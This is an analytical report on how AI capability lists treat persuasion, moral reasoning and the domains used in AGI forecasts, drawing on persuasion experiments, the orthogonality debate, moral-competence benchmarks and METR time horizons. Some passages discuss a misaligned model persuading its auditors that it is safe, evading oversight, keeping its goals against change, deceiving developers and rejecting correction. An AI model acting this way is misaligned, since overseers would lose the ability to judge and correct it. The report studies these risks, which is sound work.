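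On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these systems are clearly above Medium, which required them only to match a typical person. It is hard to say whether they are High, because that level compares them with someone who can change a whole country, and such a person has followers and publicity as well as good arguments. They are well short of Critical, since about half of the opponents still did not support the proposal after the conversation. If OpenAI had kept the old scale, it would now have to decide whether its best models were High, and so whether it could release them without further safeguards.

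### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether AI can get people to do more than move a slider on a survey. In conversations averaging seven minutes, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

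The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, so much of the effect on behaviour came from mobilising existing supporters.

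Across the versions of the AI and its instructions, the researchers found no significant correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one. Even so, a company that tested only opinions could not assume that it had measured its model's ability to change behaviour.

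In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI had a large advantage over the professionals, though the sums were small.

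Unlike the contests, Google DeepMind's own study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), measures a model's efficacy (how much it changes what people believe and do) separately from its propensity to use manipulative techniques. As with other capabilities, efficacy matters most for misuse, and propensity for what a model might do unprompted. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India, and some decisions had real stakes.

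### From minutes to months

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to the participants in their opinion experiments, and 2,782 rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after the first time. The AI's effect had fallen by about 85 percent, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it had outlasted the human persuaders' effect, which had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment made a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

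Arguments about takeovers and coups require a much stronger kind of influence than getting someone to sign a petition, which takes a minute and carries little risk. An engineer who smuggles a model out of a company's servers, or an officer who orders troops to arrest the government, risks prison. They may also have to keep helping for months while friends and colleagues try to change their minds.

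An average effect is also a poor guide to this danger. Suppose an AI talks to a million people and persuades one in a thousand to do something extreme. The average barely moves, but the AI has gained 1,000 helpers, which might be enough for a large fraud. It would probably not be enough for a coup, which needs the cooperation of particular people, such as the commanders of troops near the capital. The risk of a coup therefore depends on how reliably an AI can win over a chosen person. That ability is closer to OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described convincing "almost anyone", than to what the experiments have measured.

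A coup would also require the social skills to judge whom to approach, make deals between rivals, keep secrets and hold a group together under pressure. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger tests very little of this, so even an AI that beats every debater may lack most of the social skills a takeover requires.

### Elections and the people who oversee AI

The case for listing persuasion rests on elections as well as coups. Small changes in opinion can decide close elections, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that the campaigns with the most capable AI could gain power. Even if campaigns had equal access, the companies that build the models could still tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

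Sceptics can reply that persuasion is useless without an audience. Suppose 5 percent of voters discuss an election with a persuasive AI and 4 percent of them switch from one leading candidate to the other. That changes 0.2 percent of votes and moves the gap by 0.4 points. If half of all voters had the conversation, the gap would move by 4 points. A campaign may struggle to get millions of people to chat with its AI for a quarter of an hour, particularly without paying them. A company whose chatbot people already use would find it much easier. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the sceptics' reply is a weaker answer to the worry about developers than to the worry about campaigns.

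A model with bad aims might also undermine human oversight by persuading its auditors that it was safe, or that a worrying test result was a mistake. Overseers have to read much of what the model writes, so it would not have to find an audience. Expertise may offer only limited protection. In the opinion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

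Auditors have defences that the participants lacked. They can check a model's claims against records of what it did, ask colleagues for a second opinion and wait a day before deciding. They could also limit the length and speed of the model's messages, which removed its advantage over coached debaters in the experiments. But the model would still argue about as well as a champion, and auditors who accept only short answers may miss information they need.

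The company lists poorly cover a model that openly argues its auditors into a bad decision, without hiding anything or lying. Google defines harmful manipulation as misuse by people, and the examples in OpenAI's definition are public campaigns. Both companies list the ability to evade oversight separately, but they describe it mainly as stealth and deception. Such a model might therefore not reach a threshold under either heading.

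Persuasion can also substitute for physical power, but so can money, hacking or authority that people grant willingly, as in the takeover scenarios described earlier. A system's inability to persuade people well would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe. Exceptional skill at persuasion would also make it easier for a system to use several of these other substitutes.

### Slow harm and social defences

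Zvi Mowshowitz strongly opposed OpenAI's decision and could find only one technical ground for it in the framework, which requires that harm be immediate or impossible to repair. Mass persuasion might not meet that requirement, because it takes time and people can change their minds back. Mowshowitz replies that people might not want to change back, because the AI could persuade them to leave the damage alone, and that an AI at the old Critical level for persuasion could even convince people that it was not at that level.

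This reply holds for an extremely persuasive system like the one the Critical threshold described. It is weaker for the systems researchers have tested, because most participants' opinions drifted back without anyone trying to restore them. But some temporary changes of opinion have lasting consequences. A voter who changes her mind for two weeks around an election may help choose a government that serves for five years, and an auditor who is wrong for one afternoon may approve a dangerous release.

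OpenAI also argues that the best defences lie outside the model. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable to rely on the company's terms of service. He considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release, and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. He is right about the ambiguity. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could lead believers in conspiracy theories to question them, but the same skill can also spread such theories. His point about evaluation now looks only half right, because researchers can measure changes in opinion fairly precisely with a few thousand participants, but nobody knows how well those measurements predict severe harm.

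Social defences also have gaps. Research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues has not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. A company can monitor conversations on its own service, but not those of someone running their own copy of a model whose weights are public. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to some individuals, such as children and people with little understanding of AI. Harm to scattered individuals would rarely meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the average adult's resistance to persuasion is a poor guide to everyone else's.

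The evidence justifies putting persuasion on the list with modest duties, such as testing each major new model before release and publishing the results. It does not yet justify halting development when a model beats human debaters, because the measured effects are too short-lived and the actions people were persuaded to take required too little of them. Google's framework comes close to this approach. An alert that a model may be nearing the manipulation threshold leads to a risk assessment and a response plan, but the framework sets no lower level for models whose manipulation could do significant but not severe harm.

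### Results that would change the answer

Field trials would be the most direct test of the argument about elections. Researchers could offer voters a political chatbot without paying them to use it, randomise who received the offer, and check public records to see who voted. If few people used it and turnout did not change, OpenAI's decision to leave the problem to monitoring and society would look sounder. A lasting change in turnout, at a cost that a small group could afford, would be a good reason to restore a formal threshold. Votes are secret, so researchers would have to rely on surveys to learn whether anyone had switched sides.

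Long relationships with AI could matter more than any single conversation. If each of ten conversations left behind a further 1.9 points, they would move someone by 19. If each one only renewed the same fading effect, the person would end up about where one conversation would have left them. Nobody can tell from a single conversation which is closer to the truth. A year-long trial could answer the question by giving people an assistant to use every day and having it favour one side of an issue for half of them. The trial would need participants' informed consent and a thorough debriefing.

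To test whether persuasion weakens oversight, researchers could give professional auditors a model with a fault known only to the researchers, let only some of the auditors talk to it, and compare how often each group approved it. If the auditors who talked to the model approved it more often, developers would have a reason to treat persuasion as a threat to their other safeguards, even if its effect on elections turned out to be small. If conversation made no difference, or helped the auditors find the fault, the case for a separate persuasion threshold would depend mainly on the risk of misuse.

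## Whether moral judgment counts as a capability

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and his 2014 definition covers virtually all domains of interest, which plainly include ethics. Read literally, both definitions imply that a superintelligence would understand right and wrong better than anyone alive. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns everyone into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. It is hard to see why a machine with that understanding of ethics would do this. But if the 2014 definition is not meant to cover ethics, it should state this large exception to "virtually all domains".

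### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this puzzle into an objection to the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goals.
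3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. An argument that changes a word's meaning this way is invalid, like the argument that rivers have banks, banks lend money, and so rivers lend money.

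Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because thinking about goals is part of general intelligence. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing, and stop. Defenders of the argument would have to explain why a much more intelligent machine would not do the same.

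If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat every human player with no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that people might switch it off and that it could prevent this by seizing the power supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can look beyond the game would never ask whether winning matters. Their example is a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. The standard argument assumes that it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find this distinction arbitrary.

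They still think a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but in their view this would not be a risk from superintelligence.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The second premise is known as the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

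Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

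Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the meaning shifts. Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence by its breadth and also repeats the orthogonality thesis, which is about planning. But the argument can be rebuilt without the word "superintelligence". The first premise can be limited to the abilities that bring power, such as hacking, strategy and persuasion, and the second to the claim that those abilities are compatible with harmful goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important domains.

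The rebuilt argument uses the same list of abilities throughout, so the charge of equivocation no longer applies, but it is still unclear whether the second premise is true. Strategy and persuasion require understanding people, which probably includes understanding their morals, and a machine with that understanding might come to question its own goals.

### Thinking about a goal without giving it up

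Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goals but argues that it would hardly ever change them. Suppose a machine that aims to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because maximising paperclips is still its goal. Switching would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal.

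Häggström gives examples of exceptions. In one, a more powerful machine gives the paperclip maximiser an ultimatum. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the other machine will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

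Because of such cases, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström distinguish two versions of the thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The strong version holds that intelligence and goals can be paired freely in any environment. The weak version holds only that, for almost any pairing, some environment allows it. The ultimatum refutes the strong version. The weak version is enough for an argument about danger only if those environments resemble the real world.

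Häggström also answers that the Go program could certainly consider the idea that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", killing everyone is not bad in itself, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe falsely that it is. This answer depends on defining "bad" by the program's own goal, and Häggström recognises that anyone who believes in objective moral truths will reject that definition.

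One of Müller and Cannon's comparisons fits his account quite well. They liken instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general's broader view still serves a fixed aim, victory. Whether the war is just is a separate question, and many able generals have fought for bad causes.

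Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people sometimes change even their deepest goals. Häggström attributes these changes to people's confusion about exactly what their final goals are. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive such as hunger, which people do not revise. Neither answer settles the question for current AI systems. Häggström's argument is about a machine with one clear and stable goal, and it is not obvious that a language model has one. A system with vague or conflicting goals might well revise them after reflection, though the new goals could be worse.

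### Knowing what is right and caring about it

According to Dung, the objection misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do, yet have no interest in doing it. Philosophers call a person like this an amoralist, for example a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but has no motivation to follow it.

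Some philosophers deny that an agent could have moral knowledge without any motivation to act on it. Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. David Hume, by contrast, thought that belief could not move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom writes that his thesis does not require Hume to be right. For instance, a strong enough desire might override whatever motivation moral beliefs supply, or a machine might plan extremely well but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

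Häggström sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

Dung calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that it would defeat most of his argument. He cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both views. The true share is probably lower, because realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism. This suggests that the guarantee depends on a combination of views that only a minority of metaethicists hold,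 though the survey does not give the probability that those views are true.

Even if internalism is true, it may do little to reduce the risk from AI. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not have prevented the killing.

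A machine that acted on objective morality could also be dangerous. If objective morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence would have a reason to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book and proposed setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals as a compromise.

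Häggström concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. If the risk is 10 percent when the Tall Order is false and zero when it is true, a one-in-five chance that it is true lowers the overall risk to 8 percent.

The dispute over the domain list therefore depends on what a high score for moral judgment would mean. If it only requires giving the right answers to moral questions, a superintelligence could score well and still be dangerous. If it also requires caring about those answers, a machine that killed everyone would not count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous.

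### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it to be likely. This is a fair criticism of any argument that infers a high probability of catastrophe from the thesis alone.

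Some writers think intelligence will usually bring good values. Dung discusses a 2020 paper by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, a machine that became generally intelligent would normally acquire moral sensitivity too, though there could be exceptions.

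*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values, because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for animals but not very reassuring about machines. Developers choose what to reward, and a machine that did acquire values by needing to survive might put its own survival before ours.

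*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that existing language models show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less likely to follow a badly worded instruction in a monstrous way that its author never intended. This is good evidence against the risk that a machine causes disaster by misunderstanding what people want, but it does not address the risk that a machine understands what they want and pursues a different goal. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses AI models' answers to dilemmas from science fiction to challenge the orthogonality thesis, has the same limitation.

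Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning, which developers can use to train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, however pointless. Video game AIs often find ways to score without playing as intended, and some have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely. Such systems are very skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody would choose on reflection. Dung acknowledges that a game is much narrower than the real world. Nobody knows whether training on any arbitrary reward could give a system the full range of abilities a superintelligence needs. If it could not, there would be some limits on the goals a system with those abilities could have.

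### How researchers test moral reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the tests mostly check whether a model agrees with human judgments on carefully chosen cases. A model can pass such a test for bad reasons. For example, it might correctly advise a doctor not to lie to a patient only because its training data contained a nearly identical case.

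In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. They recommend tests designed to expose false competence as well as tests for real competence. Moral competence is hard to evaluate partly because a decision can depend on many moral and non-moral details of its context. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model with users everywhere needs a different standard from one that serves a single community.

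The distinction between performance and competence matters when people rely on AI advice. Someone who finds a model's moral advice wise has judged its performance, and plausible advice is easy to mistake for competence. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of an AI model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. The authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, since nobody can test every case in advance.

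*MoReBench* (2025) tests a model's reasoning as well as its answer. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, of which 59 percent ask the model to advise a person and 41 percent have the model make the decision itself. In one, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses, at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A perfect response meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

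The criteria reward good reasoning more than a particular conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a strength in a field without agreed answers. But even the expert arguments, at about 500 words each, scored little more than half marks, so a model might outscore them by being more exhaustive without being wiser.

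To discourage long-windedness, a harder version of the test adjusts the score for length:

adjusted score = score × 1,000 / L,

where L is the average length of the model's responses in characters. A model that scores 60 with responses of 4,000 characters drops to 15, while one that scores 40 with responses of 1,000 characters stays at 40. The choice between the two versions can therefore reverse a ranking. The researchers justify the adjustment by noting that people often have to make moral decisions quickly, but for a hospital ethics committee a longer analysis might be worth the time.

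The test reflects other choices too. About 83 percent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. An AI model grades the responses, and its lowest agreement with human graders, across three models and two kinds of dilemma, was 76 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Only 8 percent of the criteria concern whether the outcome is harmless, so a response could fail all of those and still meet the other 92 percent.

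The researchers found that neither the usual gains from scale nor scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well models reasoned about morals. If moral reasoning came automatically with general intelligence, moral reasoning scores should rise with the others. The result is therefore some evidence against Railton's suggestion, although it covers only models released by 2025 and one grading method. It also means that anyone who leaves moral reasoning off a list of abilities cannot infer from the other scores how well a model does it.

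### Whether the scores predict conduct

*MoReBench* grades what models write, including the reasoning they produce before they answer. Even when a dilemma puts the model in charge, the model only writes about the decision and does not carry it out. A model that reasons well about whether to deceive its developers may still deceive them when it has a real opportunity and something to gain.

Haas and colleagues consider moral competence important for predicting behaviour, and they are probably right about failures in unfamiliar cases. A model that understands why a rule matters should apply it better in such cases than one that has memorised examples, provided it is trying to do what is right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". This definition includes conduct but still describes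 an ability, and an embezzler may have that ability to the same degree as an honest accountant.

The limited evidence from 2026 gives little reason to infer models' conduct from their answers. Jung and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores did not match their behaviour, but this is a warning only by analogy because the questionnaires did not test moral reasoning. OpenAI came closer to testing conduct when it gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a chance to attack surrounding security systems. Researchers could give many models both a moral reasoning test and a test like OpenAI's, then see whether the models that reason better attack less often. They would need to compare models of similar general ability, since a weak model may behave well only because it fails to notice the opportunity to attack.

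Moral reasoning belongs on a list of abilities, while moral conduct needs a separate test. Burnell and colleagues keep values separate from abilities, but their ten faculties do not include moral reasoning. A low score on moral reasoning would be a good reason not to let a model allocate organs. But a high score would not show that the model was safe to give power to, and the ability might even help it do harm, since knowing what people consider right makes it easier to manipulate them.

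In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) argues that a system is not truly general unless it has "normative generality", the ability to re-examine the goals it has been given and recognise that some are destructive or not worth pursuing. Under this stricter definition, a paperclip maximiser would not count as AGI, but AGI would be harder to reconcile with human control. A machine that can reject goals could also reject good ones, or reject its developers' right to correct it. Developers who trained for this ability would need a way to tell whether the machine's judgments were sound before letting it act on them.

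## How the list changes forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone

If a definition requires a system to pass in every domain, AI reaches the milestone only when it masters the last one. Let t₁ to tₙ be the years in which AI reaches the pass level in each of n domains. The date of the milestone is then

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

When a definition of AGI requires competence in every domain on a list, adding a domain can delay the forecast date or leave it unchanged, but can't bring it forward. Two forecasters who agree about when AI will become competent in each domain can therefore give AGI dates decades apart if only one of them includes plumbing in the list.

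A longer list can also lower the chance of reaching the milestone by a given year. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, for each of four domains, AI has a 70 percent chance of reaching the required level by 2030. The chance that it does so in all four is 24 percent if the domains are independent, but 70 percent if AI always reaches that level in all of them together.

### Every task and every occupation

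In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and they published the results in January 2024. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Other surveys have used this name for AI that only matches a typical person in most professions.) They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues report that the median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

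The 69-year gap is in the wrong direction because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but both groups in the survey were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

The gap more likely arose because the two questions brought different work to mind. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could take over particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. People who have just thought of a hard case will probably give a later date. The question about "every task" included no such reminder, and AI researchers may have pictured mostly work at a computer. The survey is therefore good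 evidence that forecasts depend on which domains people have in mind, but not that the two milestones are 69 years apart.

Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year in which the chance of reaching the milestone hits 50 percent, or for the chance of reaching it by a particular year. That effect is much smaller than 69 years.

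Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The definitions had not changed, so researchers had become more optimistic about AI. Public forecasts are harder to compare over time because definitions of AGI have come to cover fewer domains. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that many definitions dropped physical tasks, then narrowed again to most of the economically valuable tasks that people do at a computer. Each of those changes brings AGI closer without any technical progress.

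In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents had not yet seen the reasoning models of 2024, so the survey is now more useful for studying the effect of wording than for predicting dates.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when an AI system will first meet each of two sets of requirements. A system has to meet all four requirements in a set.

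| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90 percent on sentences that take common sense to interpret | Average 90 percent on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each |
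| Technical skill | Beat 75 percent of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90 percent of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body |

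The model car is the only physical requirement on either list. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on thresholds like these had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even where the requirements included robotics. The car may therefore not delay the second milestone by decades, even though robots have improved more slowly than software.

This is partly because the pass levels differ. A robot has to build the car but doesn't have to do it cheaply, whereas both AI Impacts definitions require machines to cost less than workers. Judging by Anthropic's figures on robot prices, discussed earlier, the cost requirement could add decades for physical work.

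Some requirements can also delay the milestone while measuring little about a model's ability. Language models learn from text that probably includes many old SAT exams, so a model could be excellent at mathematics and still break the rule about training data. None of the eight requirements tests hacking, biology or long-term planning, so even an accurate forecast on either question is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous.

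### How METR calculates a time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task AI can complete instead of setting a single milestone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

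P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability formula at the start. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. The slope β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original tasks, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

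The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon. The odds of success have to be 4 to 1, so

h₈₀ = h / 2^(ln 4 / β),

which is about a fifth of h when β is 0.6. A model with a five-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of about one hour at 80 percent.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon can have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

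Software suited this method because a program can check the answers. It also matters for one of METR's main concerns, which is whether AI could automate AI research. The current tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that its testers, much like new hires, know little about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do work that takes an experienced employee a day.

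Readers often draw the broader conclusion anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share the chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, most of whom do not write software.

### The latest figures

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably the task length at which the models succeed 50 percent of the time, METR's usual headline figure.

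The horizon is much shorter at an 80 percent success rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) contrasts 12 hours at 50 percent with 70 minutes at 80 percent. It attributes both figures to Astra, but they appear to belong to Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model whose horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours at 50 percent, the average slope implies about eight hours at 80 percent, and the steeper drop in Huxiu's figures implies about four.

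All of these numbers are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and the time horizon of a work week that METR reported in November is already at the edge of her range. Her forecast covered only software, so the choice of domains did not cause the error.

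The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large changes a forecast date by only about four months.

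### Other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. It had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans, so the individual results are noisy.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
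| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Understanding video | No meaningful horizon | None |

One reason for the short horizons in computer use may have been inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the paper introducing one benchmark attributed 75 percent of failures. Video has no meaningful horizon because longer videos were not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

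A forecaster who extrapolated from software in 2025 would therefore have given a much earlier date for "AI that can do an hour of work" than one who extrapolated from computer use. METR (2026) repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. The comparison also left out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. METR pointed out that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires, which are the skills METR had the least data on.

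The choice of tasks matters even within one domain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data on AI research and other work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models in September, Naam projects a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

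The larger ratio probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derives the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's tests, and METR's November result implies only four to eight hours. That lower range gives a gap of 20 to 40 times, which is still very large for two measures that both cover technical work. Unlike much of the work inside a company, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking.

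### Astra and the claims of September 2026

Claims that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra dated the milestone without listing the domains it requires. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had given a definition or a test, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

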